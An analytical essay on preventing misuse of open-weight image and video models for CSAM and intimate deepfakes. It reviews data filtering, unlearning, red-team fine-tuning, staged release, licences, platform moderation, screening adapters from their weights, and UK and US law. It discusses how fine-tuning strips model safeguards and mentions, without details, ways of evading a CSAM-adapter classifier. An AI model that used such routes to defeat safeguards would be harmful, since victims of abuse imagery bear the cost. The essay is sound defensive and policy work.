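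Amro Abdalla and Sarah Adel Bargal worked on both *GIFT* and the filtering study with Creţu, one an optimistic result about open weights and the other a pessimistic one. The results are compatible, since filtering only leaves an ability out, whereas immunisation is meant to make it hard to add. If immunisation holds up in larger tests, it could matter more for open image models than better filters would. For now, an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) is right to call technical protections for open-weight models "immature".

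### Testing what people can turn the model into

Developers usually test a model by entering prompts and examining the pictures. This works reasonably well for a closed service, because most of its users can change only the prompt. Someone who downloads the weights can change the model itself, so a model that refuses every harmful prompt at release may comply after some further training.

Creţu and colleagues express the difficulty of misuse as a length of time:

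t₁ + t₂ × Q

Here t₁ is the time needed to alter the model, t₂ is the time to make and check one picture, and Q is the number of attempts before success is likely. Users of most closed services cannot alter the model, so the developer tries to make Q very large. With open weights, a large Q offers little protection if brief training can make it small again. The researchers therefore want t₁ to approach the effort of training a new model from scratch. The developer cannot measure t₁ with prompts alone, so it has to fine-tune the model as an attacker would and see how much effort that takes.

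Testing with prompts can also be misleading about the unaltered model. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 with five newer open models that combine language understanding with image generation. On one set of detailed prompts, 28% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large were unsafe, compared with 61% for the worst of the newer models. But Stable Diffusion often failed to follow prompts. In a separate test with complicated prompts, 80% of its pictures were garbled, and a classifier counted nearly all garbled pictures as safe. Even when the researchers replaced the unsafe words with harmless ones, 75.5% of its pictures were garbled. Its unsafe rate with Chinese prompts was zero because it could not follow them.

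A low score may therefore reflect a model's poor ability to follow prompts, which will probably improve in the next version. This may help explain a trend that Friedrich and colleagues found among 17 open-weight models released between October 2022 and early 2026. On the same prompts, the unsafe share of output rose by about six percentage points a year. Developers may have become less careful, but their models had also become better at following prompts.

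In 2025, Wallace and others did hostile fine-tuning on OpenAI's open-weight language model before its release, according to Kamachee and colleagues, who found no such case for video models. Kamachee and colleagues read the English-language reports and licences of the ten popular open model families in their study and wrote to all the developers, but got only one brief reply.

| Measure | Model families, out of ten, whose developers reported it |
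|---|---|
| Filtering sexual content from the training data | 2 (one of them only by email) |
| Unlearning or resistance to retraining | 0 |
| Testing whether the model can make sexual content | 2 (one of them only by email) |
| Testing after hostile fine-tuning | 0 |
| Staged release | 0 |
| A licence that mentions intimate images made without consent | 5 |

Nvidia's Cosmos had the most detailed account of testing, at a paragraph or more.

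The record for image models looks similar. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) examines the only technical report that Black Forest Labs has published on any FLUX model. The company wrote one to three sentences about one of five kinds of safety technique and did not mention the other four. A developer may do more than it reports, and it may have good reasons not to describe its defences in detail, but outsiders then can't tell whether it was careful or learn which measures work. Friedrich works at Black Forest Labs, and *No Safe Dose* contains far more about the effect of filtering than the company's report.

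Developers also face a legal obstacle, because making CSAM is a crime even if the purpose is to test a safeguard. According to Mai and colleagues, a British law of 2026 lets the government authorise approved organisations to run such tests, but the scheme is not yet operating, and the United States has no equivalent. Developers can use a harmless substitute, as Creţu and colleagues did, or try to assess a model without making any pictures, the approach named in the title of *Evaluation without Generation* (2026). Neither obstacle explains the lack of tests for adult content, which are legal in most places.

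### Releasing in stages

The idea of releasing a model gradually is older than Stable Diffusion. In *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research* (2019), Aviv Ovadya and Jess Whittlestone suggested that researchers who work on generated pictures, sound and video should decide separately what to publish, when, and to whom. They might, for example, publish a paper at once, hold back the trained model for some months, and then give it only to people who ask for access. Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) arranged the choices on a scale with six levels:

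1. The developer keeps the model entirely to itself.
2. It widens access gradually.
3. It hosts the model and lets people use it through a website.
4. It lets other programs call the model through an interface.
5. It offers the weights for download.
6. It publishes everything, including the training data and code.

A developer can move down this list one level at a time and stop if it finds a problem. It cannot move back up from the fifth level, so it has to learn whatever it hopes to learn from real users before then. Kamachee and colleagues recommend test versions and hosted fine-tuning, in which people train the model on the developer's computers. OpenAI offers this for one of its closed language models. Hosted fine-tuning is especially useful for a model that the developer means to publish, because the developer can see what people try to turn the model into and respond before releasing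 the weights. A preview that hands out the weights gives the developer much less information, and the weights may leak.

A preview period before release achieves little unless the developer has decided beforehand what to look for and which findings would make it retrain the model or keep the weights private. Stable Diffusion had a 12-day preview, but Kamachee and colleagues found no report that anyone used it to test for intimate fakes. Commercial pressure discourages such delays, since a rival can publish first while a finished model stays private.

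Some companies now publish the weights of one version of a model and withhold those of a stronger version. Black Forest Labs, for example, published FLUX.1 [dev] but kept the stronger FLUX.1 [pro] behind a service. This protects the company's income and limits what people can alter. But the published model is still capable, so the company still needs to test it before release.

### Licences, sign-up gates and watermarks

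Stable Diffusion came with the CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence, which lets people use, alter and sell the model but forbids certain uses. For example, they may not use it to break the law, exploit or harm minors, defame or harass others, or spread information they know to be false in order to harm someone. The same restrictions apply to altered versions that people pass on.

A private user can ignore the licence terms. The developer does not know who has the file or what they make with it, and someone willing to commit a crime with a model is unlikely to be deterred by a breach of contract. The licence also reserves the developer's right to restrict misuse remotely, but that is hard to enforce on a file that works without an internet connection.

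Firms are easier to hold to a licence than individuals because they have a name, customers and money to lose, and they usually depend on other companies for hosting and payments. If an undressing website runs on a model whose licence forbids that use, the developer has grounds to complain to those companies or to sue. Honest firms can also learn from the terms what they must keep their own customers from doing. However, the licence helps victims only if somebody finds and pursues violators, and developers earn nothing from that work.

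There is no sign among the ten video models that licence terms alone reduce misuse. Stable Video Diffusion's licence has two sections on intimate images, but the model had a larger share of the sexual forums on Reddit than of the other forums there. Wan's licence does not mention intimate images, and people also used Wan heavily for sexual content.

Sign-up gates require people to give contact details and agree to rules before they can download a model. Mai and colleagues point out that a gate can record who obtained a model but cannot control what that person does with it. The record may help an investigator if the details are genuine, but it does not cover anyone who got the file from someone else.

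Watermarks can help the police investigate crimes, though they do not prevent abuse. If officers find a watermarked picture on a seized computer, they can use the mark to identify the model that made it. Along with other evidence, that may help them tell whether the owner created the picture or only downloaded it. However, fine-tuning the model may stop it from watermarking any later pictures.

### What the options cost

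| Option | Main cost | Who finds it hardest |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Labelling the whole dataset before training, and losing some harmless pictures | Small developers who train from scratch |
| Unlearning or immunisation | Modest computing, plus examples of the unwanted content | Developers who need to suppress many things at once |
| Testing after hostile fine-tuning | Skilled staff, legal advice and distressing work | Small companies and academics |
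| Staged release | Servers, monitoring and months of delay | Developers without a hosted service |
| Licence or sign-up gate | Little at first, then the expense of enforcement | Anyone without lawyers |
| Watermark | Little | Few developers |

Carefully filtering training images can take almost as much computing as training the model. Creţu and colleagues used eight data-centre processors for nine days to look for children in 34.3 million pictures. At the same rate, filtering the 2.3 billion pictures behind Stable Diffusion would have taken about 116,000 processor-hours, more than three quarters of the 150,000 that CompVis reported for training the model. At $4 per processor-hour, the filtering would have cost over $460,000. Paying people to check the pictures would cost far more.

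Not every developer has to pay to build its own filter. Stability AI filtered the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0 using scores LAION had already published. When one organisation labels a public dataset well, everyone who trains on it can filter it at almost no extra cost. Such labels would probably help small developers more than a rule requiring each of them to build its own filter.

Nearly everyone can afford unlearning. Abdalla and colleagues ran each of their experiments on a single graphics processor, so immunising a model against one concept costs very little compared with training it. A company that can afford to train a competitive image model can also afford to try unlearning and test the result.

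Many academics, by contrast, only modify a model that someone else has trained. *Diff-Aid* (2026), a paper on improving how image models follow prompts, includes a standard checklist with a question about safeguards for releasing high-risk models such as image generators. The checklist includes a note that effective safeguards are hard to provide and a request for a good-faith effort. The researchers answered that they rely on the safeguards of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, and that their method adds no risk beyond that of those models.

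That answer is reasonable for a small improvement to models that anyone can already download. It would be a poor one for a group that fine-tunes a model and publishes the new weights, since even harmless fine-tuning can weaken the original protection. Such a group could at least repeat the original developer's safety tests on its own version, if the developer has published those tests. A company that trains a new base model well ahead of other open ones has more money and more responsibility, so it should be the first to take the expensive measures, especially hostile fine-tuning before release.

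## What hosting sites and payment companies can do afterwards

Most people who use an altered version of an open-weight model download one that someone else posted on a website. The company that runs the site can delete the file, restrict it or make it harder to find. Payment companies can put pressure on the site by refusing to process its customers' card payments.

### A few sites with most of the models

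*Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) lists 11 sites where users can share models. The largest, Hugging Face, had over 300,000 model pages by August 2023, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 was among its ten most downloaded models. Civitai, which specialises in image generation, had about 3 million registered users by November 2024, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026). By Civitai's own count, people used the site to train 446,000 adapters that year. Kamachee and colleagues therefore regard hosting sites, like developers, as a bottleneck between a base model and the many people who use its variants.

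Hosting sites let visitors search for models, look at example pictures and read instructions, as well as download files. When a site deletes a model's page, newcomers lose this help, even though copies of the model survive. The archive of Civitai's models that Kamachee and colleagues searched exists to get round Civitai's moderation. One of the 11 sites on Gorwa and Veale's list was a peer-to-peer system with no content policy.

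### Civitai's bans and the models that moved

Civitai users can offer a reward to whoever makes the model or picture they want. The site restricted these requests before it restricted models. Ghosh and colleagues collected 4,847 requests posted between October 2023 and January 2025. About 62% asked for a LoRA adapter, which people can keep using long after the request has closed. The researchers identified 323 requests for depictions of real people, of which 289 concerned women and 24 were for adult content.

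In August 2024, Civitai banned requests for depictions of real people. Ghosh and colleagues report that such requests persisted and that some were still on the site when they wrote their paper. They also found that the site's notice allowing only work-safe pictures of real people appeared on 85.6% of the non-adult requests for real people but on only 58.3% of the adult ones, where it mattered most. The second figure is based on just 24 requests, ten of which lacked the notice. The researchers did not compare the number of requests before and after the ban, so the ban may have reduced them without ending them.

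Mainstream payment processors withdrew from Civitai in 2025, and the site turned to cryptocurrency. In May it extended its ban to all models of real people. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) connects Civitai's policy changes with the TAKE IT DOWN Act, an American law against sharing intimate images without consent, which Congress had just passed. Because the payment companies and the law put pressure on Civitai at the same time, the dates do not show which mattered more.

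Payment companies can influence only sites that need their services, and an archive that gives files away has no card income to lose. The rewards on Civitai were also small, averaging $6.00 for requests for adult content and $5.30 for others, and comments suggest that some users paid each other outside the site. Withdrawing card payments therefore threatens the site's finances more than it discourages people willing to make an adapter for about $6.

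Users organised to save the models of real people that Civitai had banned. According to 404 Media, they archived more than 5,000 and uploaded them to Hugging Face, a larger and better-funded site.

Hugging Face had removed a controversial model before. In June 2022, a researcher uploaded GPT-4chan, a language model he had trained on posts from a forum known for hate speech. Gorwa and Veale describe how the company, which had no content policy for such a case, worked out its response in public. Its chief executive first suggested keeping the model online with more warnings and without the page where visitors could try it, but the company eventually blocked access completely. GPT-4chan was a single notorious model with an obvious purpose, whereas staff looking for 5,000 models among hundreds of thousands need some way of recognising them.

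*Evaluation without Generation* reports that Civitai used a form of unlearning to stop its own online generator from producing CSAM. But as of 2026, the company still relied on users and outsiders to report harmful models uploaded to its site.

### What happened when a large site closed

The closest evidence on whether removal works comes from the closure of a site that distributed pictures and videos rather than models. One of the largest websites for deepfake pornography closed on 5 May 2025, a week after the House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, announcing that a "critical service provider" had permanently ended its service. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treated the vote and the closure as one event and studied activity on three other forums over 48 weeks.

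They needed an estimate of what would have happened on these forums without the event. For this they used sections of the same forums that were devoted to other pornography:

Ŷ(t) = s₁Y₁(t) + s₂Y₂(t) + … + sₙYₙ(t)

Here Y₁(t) to Yₙ(t) are the numbers of posts in the other sections in week t. The shares s₁ to sₙ cannot be negative and add up to one. The researchers chose them so that the mixture followed the deepfake section as closely as possible before the event. Any gap between the two afterwards is the estimated effect.

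To check whether a gap could be due to chance, they repeated the calculation for each of the other sections as if the event had affected that one. The last column of the table gives the share of sections that departed from their own estimates at least as sharply, so a low value means that the gap is unusual.

| Section | Extra posts a week | Share of sections with as sharp a break |
|---|---|---|
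| Deepfakes, first forum | +737 | 3.7% |
| AI-generated, second forum | +103 | 2.0% |
| Fakes, second forum | +17 | 53.5% |
| Celebrities, second forum | −65 | 16.7% |
| Requests, anonymous forum | +3,294 | 10.0% |

The researchers could compare only ten sections of the anonymous forum, so the lowest possible value there was 10%. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from the forum's request section, 86.1% asked for sexual deepfakes.

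Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the event moved activity to other places instead of suppressing it. They cite a similar case in 2018, when two large sites for sex advertisements closed after Congress passed laws against sex trafficking, and the number of advertisements elsewhere rose within months.

Their figures do not show a fall in deepfake activity. But displacement probably explains only part of the increase, even if the closed site was much busier towards the end. That site had 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 130 a week, and the first forum alone gained more than five times that number. Better AI tools may also have increased deepfake posts that year, and comparing them with posts of ordinary pornography would not remove that effect. Activity on the first forum had begun to rise in March, before the vote and the closure. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users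 may have anticipated the law or reacted to the enforcement of Britain's Online Safety Act.

The study also says little about people who give up easily. Someone who posts regularly will look for another forum, while someone who was merely curious may not bother, and a count of posts mostly reflects the first kind of person. The same is probably true of people who use models. Suppose that in the invented example, 100 people make the 1,000 abusive pictures a month. Eighty casual users make one each, and 20 determined users make 46 each. A hosting site then removes the models they use. Three quarters of the casual users stop, but only a tenth of the determined ones do:

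- The number of people making such pictures falls by 60 + 2 = 62, or 62%.
- The number of pictures falls by 60 + 92 = 152, or about 15%.

This removal stopped most of the people involved, although it would look like a failure if judged by the number of pictures. It may also have spared up to 60 people a month whose classmates or colleagues would otherwise have tried the software once. The gain would be smaller if the casual users then asked the determined ones to make pictures for them, as most users did on the forum that Cui and colleagues studied. The models are also likely to survive in archives, as many of those shared on that forum did.

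Removal may achieve more if it affects something many abusers depend on. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* and several other studies map the technology behind intimate fakes, including the hosting, payment and distribution channels of undressing services. A supplier that serves dozens of these services is a better target than any one of them, if they cannot easily replace it.

### Screening adapters without making pictures

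A site that waits for complaints usually acts after people have downloaded a model. It could screen every upload instead, but generating test images is a poor way to do this. *What Lurks Within?* (2025) points out that uploaders may omit or disguise the words that trigger what a model has learned, and that existing methods need hundreds of rounds of prompts and checks. Testing for CSAM this way is also illegal in many countries.

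Hosting sites cannot rely on uploaders' descriptions of adapters alone. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) examined 63,288 adapters on a large hosting site. Only 21% came with detailed records of their training, and another 45% recorded little more than the base model, the amount of training and one keyword. Uploaders can also falsify this information.

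*Evaluation without Generation* proposes measuring how an adapter changes a model's internal responses. The software adds the adapter to its base model, feeds in random noise without a prompt, and records the activity of some inner layers during the noise-removal steps. It stops before the decoder produces an image and averages the recordings over many samples. A classifier then compares the average with those of adapters whose purpose is known.

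Africa and colleagues do not need to run the model at all. In the simplest case, the correction that an adapter makes to one layer has this effect:

ΔW x = γ (a · x) w

Here x is the layer's input and ΔW is the correction. The pattern a determines which inputs the adapter responds to, w is the pattern it adds to the output, and γ is its strength. An adapter trained on birds has to add a bird-like pattern, whatever keyword activates it, so w reveals the adapter's subject. Real corrections are more complicated, but standard linear algebra can extract the strongest output pattern from the file on an ordinary processor. A classifier can then learn which patterns go with which subjects.

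The method that measures internal responses is the only one of the two that researchers have tested on real CSAM adapters, to which they had access through authorised organisations. It detected all of them: 18 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 34 for SDXL and 74 for FLUX.1 [dev]. These are small samples, however. If a screen misses a share m of such adapters, its chance of detecting all n in a sample is

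(1 − m)ⁿ

With 18 adapters, a screen that misses 15% would still get a perfect score about one time in 20, and with 74 adapters, so would a screen that misses 4%. The researchers do not claim near-perfect detection in practice.

The method that reads weights has been tested only on harmless adapters. Africa and colleagues used the age of the people in the training pictures as a stand-in for CSAM. Their classifier scored 0.993 at distinguishing adapters trained on children, youths and adults, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they applied it to 627 adapters that had nothing to do with age, it did not confidently assign any of them to an age group. It still recognised most adapters that the researchers had disguised to look harmless in ordinary use. But CSAM combines children with sexual content, which the experiments did not include. The classifier also works for only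 one base model, so sites would have to train another whenever a new base model became popular. Africa and colleagues found two moderately effective ways to evade it and withheld the details.

False alarms are a problem even for an accurate screen, because nearly all uploads are lawful. In *Evaluation without Generation*, the screen wrongly flagged under 1% of ordinary adapters for the two Stable Diffusion models and 4.2% for FLUX.1 [dev]. Suppose that a site screens 446,000 adapters a year, that one in 10,000 is made for CSAM, and that the screen misses none of these but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would correctly flag about 45 adapters and wrongly flag about 4,460, so only about one flag in 100 would be right. That is about a dozen flags a day, which staff could review by looking at the uploader's other files, the description and the training record. If the site deleted every flagged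 adapter automatically, almost all the deleted adapters would be lawful.

### Why one victim is harder to recognise

A classifier trained on many CSAM adapters can learn what they have in common, but an adapter of one private person may be the only one of its kind, so a site has nothing to train a classifier on. The victim could supply a photograph to compare with pictures made by the suspected model, but Mai and colleagues warn that making those pictures might produce new intimate images of the victim. They suggest comparing the photograph with the model's weights instead. This may be possible, since one researcher partly reconstructed pictures of a person from an adapter's weights, but hosting sites have no established tool for it.

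Social networks are better equipped than sites that host models, because they can recognise known intimate pictures by compact fingerprints that also match slightly altered copies. Mai and colleagues found no equivalent for models of identifiable victims. Methods for fingerprinting models exist, but nobody has shown that they are reliable on a large scale.

An adapter may also contain nothing sexual and only reproduce someone's face. The abuse begins when a user combines it with a model that can generate sexual scenes. A rule against sexual models of real people would not cover such an adapter. Civitai's rule of May 2025 is easier to apply because it covers every model of a real person, but it also forbids many harmless ones.

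### Whether hosting a model is like hosting a picture

How strict a site should be depends partly on what it is hosting. Gorwa and Veale argue that a model can both contain content and serve as a tool. If a model has memorised an illegal picture and anyone can easily retrieve it, they see little difference between hosting the model and hosting the picture. Compressing an illegal file does not make it legal to share. They are much less sure what should follow when a model has not stored a picture but can produce something with the same meaning.

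Official guidance in Britain and the United States already treats data that can be converted into an illegal image as equivalent to the image. Mai and colleagues doubt that this applies easily to model weights. A compressed file returns exactly the picture that someone put in, whereas weights describe general patterns in the training data. Researchers who tried to recover 350,000 of the most frequently repeated pictures in one training set found only 109 near copies. Adapters have been studied less, but they are trained on far fewer pictures, and tests for whether a particular picture was in the training data work better on them. The comparison with hosting a picture therefore probably fits an adapter trained on one victim better than a base model trained on billions of pictures.

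A model can do more damage than a single picture because it can produce any number of pictures, but it also has more lawful uses that would be lost if a site removed it. When Hugging Face blocked GPT-4chan, one user objected that "a model is a tool". This is a good reason not to ban everything that people could misuse, which would include nearly every capable base model, but a poor defence of an adapter made specifically for abuse. Sites can reasonably judge adapters by what they were made to do, and leave the safety of base models mainly to their developers.

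### Mistakes, lawful adult content and private power

A ban on models of real people also affects those who consent. In four of the requests that Ghosh and colleagues studied, the person depicted was supposedly the requester or their spouse. The site could not check this, and a spouse who had not consented had no way to object. Requiring proof of consent would let honest users make pictures of themselves, but sites would have to collect identity documents from people who may not trust them with such records.

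Payment companies may set worse limits, because a company that wants to avoid scandal has little reason to distinguish abuse from lawful adult content. Roughly 2,300 of the requests on Civitai were for adult content, and only 24 of these were for real people. A payment company that refused all adult content would therefore affect about 100 requests for each one that openly sought an adult depiction of a real person. This ratio somewhat overstates the imbalance, because people can also misuse adapters from the 299 non-adult requests for real people. Artists who lose lawful work and victims of intimate fakes are not normally the payment company's customers in this matter, so they have no obvious way to challenge its decision.

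Hosting sites are better placed to make these decisions because they can examine the model and hear from the people involved. They also have options short of deletion. Hugging Face could have kept GPT-4chan online without its public demonstration page, and it left Stable Diffusion 1.5 online, marked as disputed, while Stability AI and Runway argued about it. Leaving a model up during a dispute is acceptable when the dispute is between companies. But if someone credibly reports a model of their own face, the site should suspend it before investigating, because a few days' suspension does the uploader little harm and nobody can recall copies made in that time if the model stays online.

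A hosting site's duties beyond answering complaints should depend on its size. A large site can afford to screen adapters and have staff review the results, but a small one may not be able to. Even a small site could compare uploads with a shared list of files that other sites have removed. This would have identified exact copies of the 5,000 models that moved from Civitai to Hugging Face, though not altered copies. But if one site wrongly removed a model, all the others could remove it too, so the list would need to include the reason for each removal, and uploaders would need a way to appeal.

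## How the law treats openly released image models

Until recently, laws against abusive images applied almost entirely to the images themselves. In England and Wales, making, possessing or sharing CSAM was already illegal, whatever software produced it. In May 2026, the British government noted in *Crime and Policing Act 2026: child sexual abuse material factsheet* that models that offenders had trained to make such images were still legal. The Internet Watch Foundation had found one web page with links to models of 128 named victims.

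Newer laws base liability on different things, including the intent behind a model, its design, its function, a lack of safeguards, or the sharing of a finished picture. This choice matters for how a law treats a general base model such as Stable Diffusion, or an adapter that someone trained to make abusive pictures. The hardest case is when someone makes sexual fakes of a woman by combining parts that are harmless on their own, such as a general editing model and an adapter that only reproduces her face.

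### Intent and design

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make or adapt a "thing" for creating CSAM, or to possess, supply or offer a thing "made or adapted for use" in this way. The definition of a thing includes programs, services and "information in electronic form", so it covers a file of weights. The maximum sentence is five years. According to PCB Byrne's *The Crime And Policing Act 2026* (2026), this offence had not yet taken effect in late July 2026, though other parts of the act were due to start on 6 November.

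Mai and colleagues read the offence as covering programs that people make with the intention of creating CSAM, not programs that are merely capable of it. The government likewise promised in its factsheet that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". A court would apply the act, not the factsheet, but the act's wording supports the promise for general base models. The offence clearly covers adapters trained on abuse images, and simply possessing one is enough to commit it.

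When the parts are harmless on their own, the legal result depends on what someone did with them. A person who merges two ordinary models to make CSAM has adapted a thing for that use. If the parts remain separate files, prosecutors need other evidence of their purpose. Any CSAM the person makes is illegal either way.

Texas chose a narrower rule. According to Mai and colleagues, the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act of 2025 prohibits developing or distributing an AI system with the sole intent of producing CSAM, and it extends to NCII. A developer with any other real purpose would seem to fall outside the prohibition. Tennessee's HB 0769 makes it a crime to knowingly produce, distribute or possess tools or services designed to create CSAM, so a prosecutor there can focus on the tool and on whether the defendant knew what it was.

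Both kinds of law don't cover general base models but can cover adapters made for abuse, though they may be difficult to enforce. Mai and colleagues found no prosecutions under the new generator laws in either country. They expect future cases to rely on where a model circulated, how people advertised it, and what prompts and file names investigators find with it. If the police find only the model, they could examine how specialised it is, but its ability to make abusive pictures doesn't prove that anyone intended it to make them. Tests of whether a model was trained on a particular illegal picture still produce too many false positives to be reliable evidence in court.

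### Missing safeguards

The other generator offence in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, prohibits making, adapting, supplying or offering a thing for use as a generator of "purported intimate images" of a person. The maximum sentence is three years. Possession alone is not an offence. The prosecution must show that a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would conclude that the defendant made or supplied the thing for that use, but it does not have to prove what the defendant was thinking. The defendant has a defence if they can prove that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent its use without the depicted person's consent.

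The Home Office and Ministry of Justice's *Sixth Supplementary Memorandum* (2026) calls this strict liability. It justifies making defendants prove their precautions because they know what they did, and because prosecution would be much harder if prosecutors had to prove that precautions were absent. Consent is part of the defence, not the definition, so a company that offers sexual pictures only of consenting adults may still have to show that it prevented other uses.

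The reasonable-person test mainly protects the developer of a general base model, because most people would not conclude that the developer made the model for intimate fakes. They might if the developer advertised it with sexual pictures of recognisable people. The developer would then have to prove that it took precautions. This is harder with open weights, because the developer can point only to what it did before release, such as filtering the data or testing the model after hostile fine-tuning. A licence and a removable output filter would probably not be enough. The act does not list the steps a developer must take, so a court might decide that the developer had done all it could before release, or that the reasonable step was to withhold the weights.

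Kamachee and colleagues argue that a company foreseeably contributes to harm if it trains a realistic video model without effective filtering, omits later safeguards and publishes the weights. Their claim is about responsibility, not existing law. If a legislature adopted it, careless developers of base models could be liable even if they never intended any abuse. The legislature would also have to specify how much care is enough, which is not yet clear from the evidence on filtering and unlearning.

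Under both English offences, a site that hosts other people's files is not liable if it did not know what a file was when a user uploaded it and promptly removes the file once it finds out. This is fair to small sites, but it gives them little reason to screen uploads, because a site that does will learn about more illegal models and have to act on each one. Deliberate ignorance is riskier with child-abuse generators, because the separate defence of not knowing fails if the defendant had cause to suspect.

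The two offences also apply to British citizens and companies when they act abroad, so Stability AI, for example, could not avoid them by training a model in another country. This rule does not cover a Chinese company that trains a model in China, although supplying the model to people in England could raise a separate legal question. Several of the most productive open-weight developers are Chinese, so the rules for British companies cover only a small part of the supply of open-weight models.

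### Function

Minnesota's HF 1606 applies to what a service does, regardless of its operator's intent. Mai and colleagues explain that it prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, software or other service from letting users "nudify" a picture of an identifiable person, doing it for them, or advertising it. The prohibition does not apply if the result depends on the user's own technical skill, which the law defines as "substantial application of individualized technological or artistic skill by a human creator".

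A law of this kind suits a closed system such as Grok. It also covers websites that describe themselves as ordinary photo editors. In one study that Mai and colleagues cite, 70% of 155 face-swapping services complied with requests for nude pictures. A prosecutor would not have to show that any of these companies meant to offer such pictures.

Open weights fit the exception less well. A developer may no longer control a model that runs on someone else's computer, and the user may need some skill to get the result. But the skill needed falls as volunteers build simpler tools, as they did for Stable Diffusion. If the exception depended on how easy the model is to use today, an app written by someone else could change the developer's legal position.

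A law based on what a tool does works well when someone combines harmless parts into a finished service, because it doesn't matter which part produced the picture. It is less clear what should happen when a user assembles the parts at home. The rule also creates a problem for app stores, because services that undress people in photos use the same operations as ordinary photo editing.

A court has halted the Minnesota law while xAI's challenge to it on free speech grounds continues, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Gericht stoppt Gesetz gegen Fake-Nacktbilder*.

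### Sharing a picture

The main federal law in the United States applies regardless of what a model is for. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to distribute intimate images without consent, including generated ones, but not to create or possess them. Online platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies, a duty enforced by the Federal Trade Commission. Britain has since adopted the same deadline, and companies there must also prevent people from uploading the images again, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026).

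A victim does not need to know which model produced the picture, so a law on sharing works equally well for open and closed models. However, it applies only after somebody has shared the image, so it doesn't cover a picture that stays on the maker's computer. Once an image is shared, 48 hours is long enough for others to copy it. In England, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 introduced a separate offence of creating intimate images without consent, but such pictures are hard to discover when someone makes them with downloaded weights.

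The table shows how each rule would probably apply to the three cases. No court has settled most of these points.

| Rule | General base model | Adapter made for abuse | Harmless parts used together |
|---|---|---|---|
| England: child-abuse generators | Outside | Covered, including possession | Covered if someone adapted them for this use |
| England: intimate-image generators | Usually outside | Covered, except for possession alone | Depends on the circumstances |
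| Texas | Outside | Covered if abuse was the sole intent | Probably outside |
| Tennessee (CSAM only) | Outside | Covered | Unclear |
| Minnesota (halted) | Unclear | Depends on who controls it and on the skill required | Covered if offered as a simple service |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Outside | Outside | Outside, but sharing the resulting picture is a crime |

None of these rules clearly applies to a developer who carelessly publishes a capable base model. They are better suited to adapters trained to generate images of particular people. Open weights also most clearly add harm through these adapters.

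### Whether weights can count as stored images

Older laws against possessing and distributing CSAM might also apply directly to base models. Official guidance treats data that someone can convert into an illegal image like the image itself, and model weights might count as such data. If they did, anyone with a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 might possess illegal images, because some of its training data was illegal.

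The low rate at which researchers have recovered training pictures makes this hard to defend. Suppose that a model had learned from all of the roughly 3,000 suspected illegal pictures in LAION-5B, and that they were as easy to recover as the much-repeated pictures in the experiment that produced 109 near copies from 350,000. The expected number of near copies would be

3,000 × 109 / 350,000 ≈ 0.9

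The true figure is probably lower, because most of the illegal pictures were presumably repeated less often, but better recovery methods could raise it. Mai and colleagues add that existing methods require known prompts or a lot of knowledge about the training data.

Copyright law raises a similar question. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the picture agency argued that Stable Diffusion's weights were an infringing copy of its photographs. The High Court in London rejected this in November 2025 because the model did not store the photographs, but later gave Getty permission to appeal on the point. Also in November 2025, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics that its language models had memorised and could reproduce in response to simple prompts. Both rulings make sense if the test is whether the work can be recovered from the model. Neither decides how criminal law should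 treat models trained on CSAM, but they suggest that a court would want evidence that particular pictures can be recovered, not just proof that they were in the training set.

England's new generator offence largely removes the need for evidence that someone can extract a picture from an adapter, because an adapter made for CSAM is illegal either way. That evidence matters more under American federal law, which has no offence for generators.

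### Permission to test

In its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), the Home Office acknowledged that the law either blocked companies from testing for child sexual abuse material, extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images, or exposed them to significant legal risk if they did, so companies could not check when their safeguards failed. The first version of the bill allowed tests only to investigate child-abuse generators. The government replaced this with a broader power to authorise organisations to test what any technology can produce.

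The power took effect on 29 June 2026, but it protects nobody until ministers make detailed regulations and Parliament approves them. The scheme was still not operating in November. The regulations may attach conditions to each authorisation, set fees and impose fines on testers who break the rules.

This scheme matters especially for open weights, because a tester who fine-tunes a model to see whether it will make CSAM may be adapting it for a prohibited use. The generator offences already have a defence for acts done to prevent or investigate crime, which might cover some safety tests. But a company would have to rely on that defence in court after the test, so authorisation in advance would be much safer.

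Authorised testers can be exempted from the offences covering child-abuse generators and the creation of intimate images, but not from the new offence of making or supplying an intimate-image generator. A tester who fine-tunes a model to see whether it will make non-consensual intimate images might still have to rely on one of the new offence's defences. Ministers can close this gap by regulation.

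### European and American policy on open weights

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for companies that supply general-purpose models. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ computing operations and it can produce language, or turn text into pictures or video. Stable Diffusion took 150,000 processor-hours on chips that can perform about 312 trillion operations a second at most:

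150,000 × 3,600 × 312 × 10¹² ≈ 1.7 × 10²³

Training rarely reaches half of a chip's maximum speed, so the original model was probably just below the threshold. Many later image models used more computing power and may be above it.

The act exempts open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties, unless they pose "systemic risk". A model with published weights does not qualify for the exemption if its licence forbids commercial use. Developers of exempt models still have to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These duties might make it easier for outsiders to check how the training data was filtered, but they do not require a developer to prevent intimate fakes.

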